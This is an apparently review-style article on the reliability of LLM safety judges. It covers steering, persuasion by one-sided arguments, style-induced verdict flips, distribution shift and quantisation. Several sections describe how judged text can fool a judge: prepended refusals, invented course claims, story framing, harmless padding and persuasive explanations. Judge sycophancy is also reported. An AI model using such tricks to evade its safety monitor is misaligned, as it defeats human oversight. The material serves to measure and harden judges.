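*JudgeProfile* includes three Qwen3.5 judges on which the researchers tried every method. The gains are in percentage points:

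| | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before steering | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Six criteria in the prompt | +3.0 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | +4.0 | +4.1 | +1.7 |
| Reweighting, all labels | +5.7 | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | +9.2 | +6.8 | +4.9 |

Using 256 labels from each of the 17 datasets gives 4,352 labels, and using all of them gives 35,156. Reweighting makes better use of few labels than fine-tuning does because it learns only 87 weights and a constant. With all the labels, fine-tuning outperforms it at every size in this family. The researchers fine-tuned each judge only once per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

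The small judges gained more from fine-tuning, but they also had more errors to correct. Whether they were easier to steer depends on how much improvement was possible. No judge can reach 100% on these labels, because many of them record someone's taste, and nobody knows the highest achievable score. If it were 80%, the 4B judge would have started 16.2 points below it and the 27B judge 9.2. Fine-tuning with all labels would then have closed 56% of the distance for the 4B judge, 51% for the 9B and 53% for the 27B, so size would have made almost no difference. If the limit were 100%, the shares would be 25%, 20% and 17%, and the small judges would look easier to steer.

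Results for other judges in the same study suggest that a judge's starting score matters more than its size. Excluding RM-Bench, the gain from reweighting with all labels fell from 3.2 points for Qwen3.5 4B to 2.9 for the 9B and 1.9 for the 27B, then rose to 3.2 for the 122B and 4.6 for the 397B. The two largest had started slightly below the 27B, perhaps because they use only 10 and 17 billion parameters per token. Three DeepSeek-distilled models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters gained 7.4, 6.7 and 7.8 points, showing no trend with size.

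A judge can also be too weak to steer. Qwen3.5 2B agreed with only 58% of the labels, so it had plenty of room to improve, but reweighting added just 0.9 points without RM-Bench. Because of its bias towards the second answer, only 11% of its attribute comparisons gave a consistent result, which left little to reweight.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the 20B and 120B versions performed equally well on a safety task before safety training. The larger one then gained slightly more from that training.

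These results suggest that small judges gain more mostly because they start lower. Steering narrows the gap between small and large judges but does not close it. Fine-tuning with all labels reduced the 27B judge's lead over the 4B judge from 7.0 points to 2.7. It also raised the 4B judge to 72.9%, higher than the unsteered 27B judge, so a company with thousands of labels may do better to train a small judge than to buy the hardware for a larger one.

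Criteria in the prompt follow a different pattern. The researchers took the six attributes with the largest weights and either wrote them into the prompt or used them for reweighting. Both methods scored 73.3% with the 27B judge, but reweighting was 1.8 points better for the 4B and 2.8 points better for the 9B. The larger judge seems better at applying criteria that it reads, so it gains less from having software weigh them. This fits the finding from the 37-model comparison that long, detailed prompts mainly help larger judges. The 4B judge did improve with the criteria in its prompt, but probably not because it adopted the intended priorities. The weights implied by its choices moved slightly away from the target, while those of the 9B and 27B judges moved closer.

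### Adding a direction to the judge's activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. To steer a model through its activations, researchers first run it on contrasting examples, such as answers that refuse a dangerous request and answers that comply. They average the activations for each kind and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction $v$, which they add to the activation $h$ while the model is running:

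$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the opposite way.

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compare several sizes of one model family, but none of them uses a judging task. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, gave Llama 2 models questions such as "Can you help me steal money?" with a refusal and a helpful reply to choose from. They added the direction at one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in the probability of the intended choice. The effect shrank with size along this curve, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions:

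$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The fitted curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all of the fall comes between 7B and 13B. Its exact shape means little, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three such points perfectly. Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra layers in larger models weaken the effect of steering. At every size, they found it easier to steer the model away from refusing than towards it. They attribute this to safety training, which had already pushed refusal close to its maximum.

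More recent models show a similar but less regular pattern. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 models with 7B and 32B parameters to write text that was toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful to a source. They tested four methods of finding the steering directions on each kind of text, which gave 16 comparisons between the two sizes. The 7B model did significantly better in eight and the 32B model in two, and the other six were inconclusive. They steered at every layer, which should make it harder for later layers to drown out the change, so that effect may not explain why the 7B model did better more often.

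*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in Pythia, a family of research models. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of concepts that met its threshold for steerability rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average effect more than tripled. Both levelled off after 2.8 billion. Steering may therefore get easier up to a few billion parameters and harder after that, but no single family in these studies covers the whole range. How well steering works also varies greatly between behaviours, according to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), and these three studies all steered different ones.

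Researchers have also applied the method to judges, though without comparing sizes. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. Three other models supplied the reference verdicts. The aim was to correct cases in which the judge wrongly preferred its own summary. They compared a direction from averaged differences, one found by optimisation, and fine-tuning. These are the results when the judge was not told who wrote which summary:

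| Method | Wrong choices of its own summary corrected | Right choices of its own summary reversed | Right choices of GPT-3.5's summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged direction | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised direction | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The averaged direction corrected 97% of the errors, but it also reversed most of the choices in which the judge was right to prefer its own work. If each column described 100 cases, the judge would start with 200 right choices out of 300. Fine-tuning would raise this to 230, the optimised direction would leave it at 200, and the averaged direction would lower it to 187. Steering mostly made the judge less willing to choose its own work, whether or not that work was better. Similarly, a direction that pushes a safety judge towards "unsafe" might catch more harm only because it flags more responses overall, including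 safe ones.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a well-chosen direction can be quite specific. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers looked for the directions in which irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked an answer, shift a judge's activations. Adding such a direction lowered the scores of answers without the cue, and subtracting it brought the scores of answers with the cue back to nearly normal. A random direction of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect, and a direction for a different cue had less than half. But the best strength varied from about 2 to 76 depending on the cue and the layer, so each direction needed its own calibration. They also analysed Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, but three models from three families can't show a trend with size.

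Steering can worsen other aspects of a model's behaviour. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiments, stronger steering made the text less coherent and less varied. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) used steering to reduce social bias in Mistral 7B and found that it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.9%, while fine-tuning lowered it by 23.4%. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found on two models that no activation method beat a plain prompt on the intended effect without causing more side effects. The main advantage of activation methods over a prompt was that users can adjust their strength. A judge doesn't need to write varied prose, but a loss of general knowledge could make it worse at recognising harm.

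Steering may be more useful for producing training data than for running the judge. Deshpande and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B classifier using the steered text as examples of bad behaviour. For three of the four kinds of behaviour, the best classifier trained this way beat one trained on text obtained by prompting. But only 41 of the 136 steering settings did better than prompting, so a company would have to test the settings carefully.

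### Steering by argument

The model being judged can also steer its judge, for example by adding a persuasive explanation of why its answer is harmless. A good judge should consider relevant reasons without simply siding with whoever argues best. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how well 20 LLM judges do this in legal cases, counting several models twice, once with more reasoning and once with less.

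They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Each judge then read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, and decided the case. Because advocates took either side at random, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of $n$ cases against each other, persuadability is

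$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

Persuadability is 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, and its maximum is 0.5. The judges' average persuadability over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

In another experiment, each judge first decided a case without hearing any arguments, then read one by GPT-5.1 for the opposite side. Suttle and Lillis gave the argument either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to the judge's own earlier verdict. The Qwen3 judges are the only open family with two sizes:

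| | 8B | 8B, reasoning | 32B | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadability with two advocates | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Verdict changed when the parties swapped order | 28% | 31% | 20% | 26% |
| Verdict changed by one argument, fresh prompt | 81% | 72% | 81% | 93% |
| Verdict changed by one argument, as a reply | 84% | 78% | 65% | 69% |

With two advocates, the 8B judge is less persuadable than the 32B, which may mean that it is more independent or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest persuadability scores, about 0.09, yet it changed 58% of its verdicts when the parties swapped order, which is no better than deciding at random.

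The results are clearer in the experiment with one argument, where GPT-5.1 changed its verdict 6–19% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7–11%, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed theirs 53–85% of the time. Size can't fully explain this difference, because DeepSeek's open models are far larger than 70B and still changed their verdicts 46–76% of the time. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger judge resisted better only when it could see its earlier verdict.

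More reasoning did little to protect judges from persuasion. In the experiment with one argument, the judges with more reasoning were less persuadable in 19 of 30 comparisons, which is not far from chance. With two advocates, more reasoning usually made the large closed models slightly less persuadable but made Qwen3 32B more persuadable.

How the argument reached the judge sometimes mattered more than size or reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11–18% of the time when it read the argument in a fresh prompt, but 55–66% of the time when the argument came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It seems wise to give a safety judge a fresh prompt for every case and never let the judged model reply to it.

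A safety judge that reads the judged model's explanation normally gets only one side, so the results with one argument are more relevant. They probably overstate the danger, because experienced judges had disagreed on these cases and changing a verdict on them can be reasonable. An answer that plainly breaks a rule should be harder to defend. The Qwen3 judges also varied in 6–17% of their verdicts with no argument.

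### Size trends by method

This table compares the results with earlier ones on written policies, prompts and guard training. "No data" means none of these studies compared several model sizes on that kind of task.

| Way of steering | Judging safety or company rules | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New written policy | Qwen3 32B far ahead of 8B without reasoning, slightly ahead with it | No data |
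| Criteria in the prompt | Accuracy fell at 0.6B and rose 11–13 points at 1.7B and 4B | Preference: +3.0, +1.4 and +2.5 points at 4B, 9B and 27B |
| Examples in the prompt | +10, +8 and +8 points at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | Reversed labels: older large models followed them, small ones mostly didn't |
| Reweighting | No data | Preference: no steady trend from 0.8B to 397B |
| Fine-tuning | +11.5 points at 20B, +13.8 at 120B | Preference: +9.2, +6.8 and +4.9 points at 4B, 9B and 27B |
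| Activation steering | No data | No data on judging. Otherwise weaker in larger Llama 2 and mostly in larger OLMo 2 models, stronger in larger Pythia models |
| Argument (unwanted) | No data | Legal cases: large closed models resist one-sided arguments far better than small ones; mixed within Qwen3 |

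## Errors caused by the style and source of the judged text

The style or source of an answer can change a judge's verdict, even when the answer contains no argument for that verdict. An apology in the first line may be enough, as may switching to a model that writes differently from those used to test the judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and similar studies changed the policy and kept the judged text the same, while other studies changed the text under a fixed policy.

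### Irrelevant features and distribution shift

An irrelevant feature is a property of the text, such as its length or layout, that doesn't affect whether the text is safe. Without human labels, a researcher can change such a feature in an answer and measure the flip rate, which is how often the judge's verdict changes.

A distribution shift is a change in the kind of text the judge receives, for example when a company replaces the judged model or users start asking about new topics. The new answers differ in content from the old ones, so there are no matching pairs of verdicts to compare. Someone has to label a sample of the new answers and measure the judge's miss and false alarm rates again.

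A judge that relies on style can become less accurate when the source of the text changes. Suppose a judge labels an answer safe if it opens with an apology and unsafe otherwise. In a test with 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, 85 of the safe ones and 5 of the unsafe ones open with an apology, so the judge is right 90% of the time. If the same judge is then used on a new model that apologises before half of its unsafe answers, the share of unsafe answers it labels safe rises from 5% to 50%.

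### Apologies, invented sources and length

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers about child sexual abuse, sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Each judge had to choose the safer answer or call a tie. The researchers tried five changes: opening with an apology, citing an invented source, closing with an offer of more help, using a longer wording with the same meaning, and swapping the order of the two answers.

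They first compared each answer with an altered copy of itself, so "tie" was always correct. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the copies with an added apology, which won 97 percentage points more often than the originals. The margin was 66 points for Llama 3 70B and 48 for Llama 3 8B, while Command R preferred the originals by 49. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the apology is the only difference between the two texts. A judge that always answered "tie" would also get a perfect score.

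The second test is closer to real use. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of answers from two different models, altered all of one model's answers and measured how far its win rate moved. An apology moved the win rate by up to 15 points, and the order of the answers moved it by up to 29. Extra length and the offer of help moved it by 2 points at most. An invented source lowered it by up to 8 points, which may be sensible, since a fake citation can make misinformation worse.

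Each family in the study has a smaller and a larger judge. In this table of win-rate changes, a positive number means that the judge favoured the apology or the answer shown first:

| Family | Apology, smaller judge | Apology, larger judge | Order, smaller judge | Order, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Command R and R Plus | −8 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Mistral 8x7B and Large | 5 | 1 | −1 | −12 |
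| Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet | 10 | 4 | −29 | −16 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 12 | 13 | −23 | −15 |

An apology shifted the win rate in either direction by an average of 9.4 points for the smaller judges and 5.0 for the larger ones. The order of the answers shifted it by an average of 11.4 points for the smaller judges and 14.8 for the larger ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that larger judges are not consistently more robust, but that conclusion rests partly on the order results, which don't apply to a judge that reads one answer at a time. The apology results matter more for that kind of judge, and in them the larger models were somewhat more robust. The first test doesn't confirm this, though, because there Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o favoured the apology more than their smaller versions did.

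Agreement with human labels did not predict robustness. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of any single judge, 71%, despite its strong preference for apologies. Command R Plus had one of the lowest, 62%, and hardly reacted to anything except order.

The researchers also combined judges into panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel was Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because the last two have opposite order biases. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it, and voting cannot remove errors that the judges share. The improvement may be somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the members using results from the same tests.

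Newer judges of general quality also show no simple trend with size. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen3 8B had the strongest order bias of 21 judges. It chose one position about 69% of the time, though its verdicts were highly repeatable. Llama 3.3 70B did so about 56% of the time, but GPT-5.4 mini was less biased than the full GPT-5.4.

The same 21 judges showed almost no tendency to prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger effects when answers were deliberately padded. Llama and two Gemini judges preferred the padded versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Length seems to matter little for safety verdicts, but any remaining bias won't necessarily favour long answers.

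### The same answer in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested verdicts on single answers with four open guard models. They took 100 answers to harmful requests, half of them unsafe, and had Mistral NeMo 12B rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. These are the miss rates:

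| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge, 13B | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest rise, 24 points, came from telling the content as a story. That is 12 of the 50 unsafe answers, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few cases the 36% has a margin of error of about 13 points. WildGuard's 10-point rise is only five answers and could be due to chance.

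The story style partly shifted the judges' thresholds. The HarmBench judge missed more harmful responses, but its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%, so its accuracy dropped by only 8 points. Llama Guard 3's threshold shifted the other way, and it raised more false alarms. The largest of the four judges was affected most, but the judges come from different developers and generations, so this isn't evidence that size makes a judge more fragile.

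Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to fool the judge by adding text to the answer. The ranking of the judges changed completely, so resistance to one kind of alteration was a poor guide to resistance to another. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, labeled every unsafe answer safe when long harmless passages surrounded it. The HarmBench judge missed no more unsafe answers than before under the same change.

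In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by leaving the answers unchanged. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 600 answers from an existing safety benchmark, 300 harmful and 300 refusals. Some additions changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a lecture on ethics. Others made a new claim, for example that the material was for a course. For most judges, they also measured how often the verdict flipped on identical input, since only flips above that rate show an effect.

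The table gives the highest flip rate that any one addition caused, counting only answers the judge had classified correctly beforehand:

| Judge | Disagreement on repeated input | Tone only | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
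| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Most judges' verdicts barely changed. GPT-4o mini's 19.9% shift came from adding a short refusal before the harmful text. That text was unchanged, though the refusal arguably alters what the answer asserts. Human reviewers checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as judge errors. The other ten came from wrong labels in the benchmark.

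Asking the judge again doesn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 three times on the answers with the course claim, 11.9% of the verdicts flipped every time. Changing the prompt helped far more with GPT-4o mini, cutting the worst flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already included instructions to ignore tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. The new, shorter prompt asked for a grade based only on whether specific, usable harmful content was present. This is easy to try on a small open judge, though the test covers only one model.

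The two guard models differ in method as well as size. Llama Guard 4 (12B) returns a short label, while gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) reasons from a written policy before answering. Either this reasoning or its training could explain why gpt-oss-safeguard resisted every addition.

### Cheaper judges and graded scores

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that runs such checks automatically. The software reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens an answer, or repeats it unchanged, and checks whether the verdict still matches the expected one. It also rewrites answers so that the correct verdict changes, to catch judges that always give the same verdict.

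They tried it on four judges and four sets of material. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether models comply with harmful requests, AgentHarm does the same for agents, and PERSUADE contains school essays with grades from 1 to 6. These are the average scores:

| | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 73.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| FORTRESS | 78.8% | 70.0% | 63.5% | 69.4% |
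| AgentHarm | 90.6% | 90.6% | 81.3% | 81.3% (Opus 4.5) |
| PERSUADE | 52.6% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 37.3% |
| Price per million tokens read | $0.24 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $3.00 |

The open Llama model matched or beat the costlier judges on all three safety sets. It has about 400 billion parameters, far too many to count as small here, although Dev and colleagues present it as moderately sized. The "17B" in its full name is the number of parameters it uses per token, which makes it cheap to run. The tests used only about ten original answers per set, or 16 for AgentHarm, so gaps of ten points could easily be noise.

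Dev and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no safety verdicts hold up better than graded scores. The raw figures support this, but guessing gets a yes-or-no verdict right about half the time and a six-point grade only about a sixth of the time. After allowing for guessing, 62% on HarmBench is no better than 48% on the essays. The essay judges' wrong grades were also often close to the right ones, and on one test with newly written essays, the judges' average error was less than half a grade. A yes-or-no verdict still has a practical advantage, because a small shift in the judge's assessment changes it only in borderline cases.

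On HarmBench, the judges did worse on layout changes, averaging 50–62% on the three tests, than on paraphrases, where they averaged 72%. The pattern reversed on FORTRESS, where they averaged 73–83% on layout changes and 58% on paraphrases. Even when the software repeated the HarmBench answers unchanged, the judges averaged only 68%, so the changes probably didn't cause many of their errors.

With agents, the overall score did not show which kinds of error each model made. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and raised 4 false alarms.

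### Answers from a different model

A judge's error rates can change with the model it judges even if its accuracy stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this distorts comparisons between models. In their example, two models both give unsafe answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It nevertheless flags 46% of one model's answers and 60% of the other's. The error rates that produce these results are:

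| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Anyone who compared the flagged shares would wrongly conclude that model A is safer, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each judged model. Zhou and colleagues' results show that error rates can differ in this way between real models. The refusal sentence flipped GPT-4o mini's verdicts on 39% of harmful answers from Vicuna 13B and 26% of those from Llama 2 7B, but only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

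*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this on a larger scale, with 6,642 human-labelled answers to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The answers came from Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, which received the requests either directly or through four automated jailbreak methods. People rated each answer from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as harmful. Four open guard models served as judges: Aegis Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge.

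On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, where guessing would score 50%, the judges were right only about 51–59% of the time. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the method used to obtain the answers.

These near-chance scores may not carry over to ordinary traffic. To save labelling work, the researchers tested the judges only on answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People considered only 22% of these harmful, so most were StrongREJECT's false alarms. The sample also lacked most of the clear refusals, which any judge gets right. This selection would not lower the other judges' balanced accuracy if their mistakes were unrelated to StrongREJECT's. The low scores therefore suggest that the judges either make mistakes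 on the same answers as StrongREJECT or are very poor on this kind of text. The labels also counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the information was wrong, so a judge using a different definition of harm would disagree with them on such answers.

Answers from the smaller judged models were slightly harder to judge, though the difference also depended on how the researchers had obtained the answers. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B correctly and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. A small model may produce more confused or half-compliant answers, which are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues found that stronger models are harder to catch, but on a different task. They were looking for shortcuts hidden behind good reasoning, while the judge here had to decide whether an answer complied with a harmful request.

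False alarms matter even more when a test makes many attempts per request and counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. With a false alarm rate of $a$ per attempt and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that relied on the most attempts appeared the most effective at producing harmful answers, but it was the least effective after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

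A judge's accuracy can depend on which models wrote the answers it was trained on. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two 8B judges and a 24B judge to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult questions. The training answers came from older, weaker models, and every judge did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Part of this drop may occur because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points for the 24B judge and 4.3 for one of the 8B judges, so the old training data also contributed to the drop. The retrained judges remained about as good on the older answers. The larger judge's original drop was not consistently smaller, although it gained more from retraining. The questions tested mathematics and knowledge, so the figures may not carry over to safety.

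New topics or phrasing can cause an even larger fall in accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard 8B correctly classified 91% of 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of 145 newly written ones. Its training data may have included the public prompts or similar ones, or the new prompts may have been harder. Its accuracy varied by only one point across seven versions of the judging prompt, so a judge can be stable across prompt versions and still do poorly on unfamiliar text.

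### Whether size helps and what to test

The evidence that size makes a judge more robust is weak. The best evidence is that apologies affected larger judges less in four of the five model families Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, but those were 2024 models comparing pairs of answers. None of these studies tests several sizes of a current family on safe-or-unsafe verdicts for single answers. Changing the prompt for GPT-4o mini reduced its worst flip rate more than any increase in size has been shown to, so it makes sense to try a content-only prompt before switching to a larger judge.

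A user can measure sensitivity to style on a few hundred of the judged model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest restyling the answers, judging them again and reporting the flip rate beside the safety score. The unchanged answers should also be judged at least twice, to show how many flips are due to chance. Flips from "unsafe" to "safe" are best counted separately, because only these let harmful answers through. The sample must also be large enough, because even if no verdict flips in $n$ independent cases, the true flip rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That is 6% for 50 unsafe answers and 1% for 300.

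Each new model being judged needs its own set of human-labelled answers. This sample has to include answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged, or the judge's misses will go uncounted. With 100 unsafe answers in the sample, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

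## What quantisation does to a judge's verdicts

If a company measures its judge's error rates and then installs a 4-bit copy to save memory, those rates no longer strictly apply, because the copy is a slightly different judge. Most verdicts will stay the same, since the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" are usually far apart, but verdicts may change in cases where the two scores are close.

### How rounding reverses a close call

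A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Quantisation software splits a model's parameters into groups, often of 32 to 128, and sets each group's scale to suit its largest value. Suppose the allowed values in one group are multiples of 0.1. A parameter of 0.34 then becomes 0.3, and one of −0.18 becomes −0.2. Each error is tiny, but there are billions of them, and every layer passes its errors to the next. By the last layer, the scores for the possible verdicts have changed a little.

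The number of parameters that share a scale can matter as much as the number of bits. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and gives each of several named options a probability. Compressing it to 4 bits changed 76% of its decisions when each whole table of parameters shared one scale, and 5.5% when each group of 32 parameters did.

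To estimate how often rounding reverses a verdict, let $m$ be the judge's margin, which is its score for one verdict minus its score for the other. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat the effect of rounding as random noise added to the margin:

$$\tilde{m} = m + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\tilde{m}$ is the margin after quantisation and $\varepsilon$ is noise that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $m$ is positive, the verdict flips when the noise is below $-m$. Dividing by $\sigma$ turns this into a question about the standard bell curve, and the answer is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of that curve below $z$. If $m$ is negative, the verdict flips when the noise is above $|m|$, which is just as likely because the curve is symmetric. Both cases therefore give

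$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The chance of a flip falls quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin, in units of $\sigma$ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 900 with margins of at least three noise units and 100 with margins of exactly one. The formula predicts about 16 flips among the 100 close calls and at most one or two among the other 900. A judge's overall flip rate therefore depends on how much noise the rounding adds and how many of its verdicts are close calls.

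Anyone with both copies of a judge can measure $\sigma$ without human labels, by running both on the same cases and taking the standard deviation of the differences between their margins.

### Eight reward models at 4 bits

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula mainly on reward models, which take a request and an answer and return a single score for the answer's quality. They used eight models, ranging from 0.6B to 8B parameters, and used each to pick the better answer in 2,985 pairs from RewardBench. The margin is the difference between the two answers' scores, and a flip is a change in which answer scores higher after quantisation.

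The study compared four ways of rounding a model's parameters to 4 bits. Round-to-nearest uses evenly spaced values. NF4 spaces its values to suit the way parameters are usually distributed, and FP4 uses a 4-bit version of the format computers normally use to store decimals. GPTQ runs sample texts through the model and chooses the rounding that changes each layer's output least.

Quantisation can change a judge's verdicts while leaving its accuracy almost the same. A 1B reward model based on Llama 3.2 scored 88.41% at 16 bits and 88.38% under NF4, but 119 of its 2,985 decisions (4.0%) changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

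Quantisation could change many of a judge's verdicts without changing its accuracy. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model and its quantised copy are both 60% accurate, both may be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of cases. At the lower end, they disagree on 80% of yes-or-no questions. By the same reasoning, two judges that are both 88.4% accurate could disagree on up to 23% of cases.

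These are the flip rates for the six reward models from one developer, in per cent. The 1B and 3B models are based on Llama 3.2 and the others on Qwen3:

| Method | 0.6B | 1B | 1.7B | 3B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPTQ | 7.7 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| FP4 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Round-to-nearest | 12.3 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

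Quantisation flipped fewer of the larger models' verdicts under every method, apart from one odd result for GPTQ at 1B. The choice of method made a big difference for the smallest models but little for the largest. The simplest 4-bit setting in a common software library selects FP4, which flipped nearly twice as many of the 0.6B model's verdicts as NF4 did.

Shewale and colleagues explain the trend using the ratio of the noise to the spread of each model's margins. Under NF4, this ratio fell from 0.34 for the 0.6B Qwen3 model to 0.10 for the 8B one. The share of decisions within two noise units of a tie, which they call the vulnerability window, fell from 25% to 7%. At least 89% of flips were inside this window for every model and method.

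Part of this trend may arise because RewardBench is easy for the larger models. The 8B model was right 95% of the time, so few of the pairs can have been hard for it to judge. This doesn't explain all of the trend, since the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 between 0.6B and 8B while the flip rate under NF4 fell by a factor of 5.6. But a safety judge of any size could flip more often than these figures suggest if it gets many borderline cases.

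For reward models, the formula overestimated the share of flips in all 30 combinations of model and method. For the 8B model under NF4, for example, it predicted 2.1%, but the actual figure was 1.2%.

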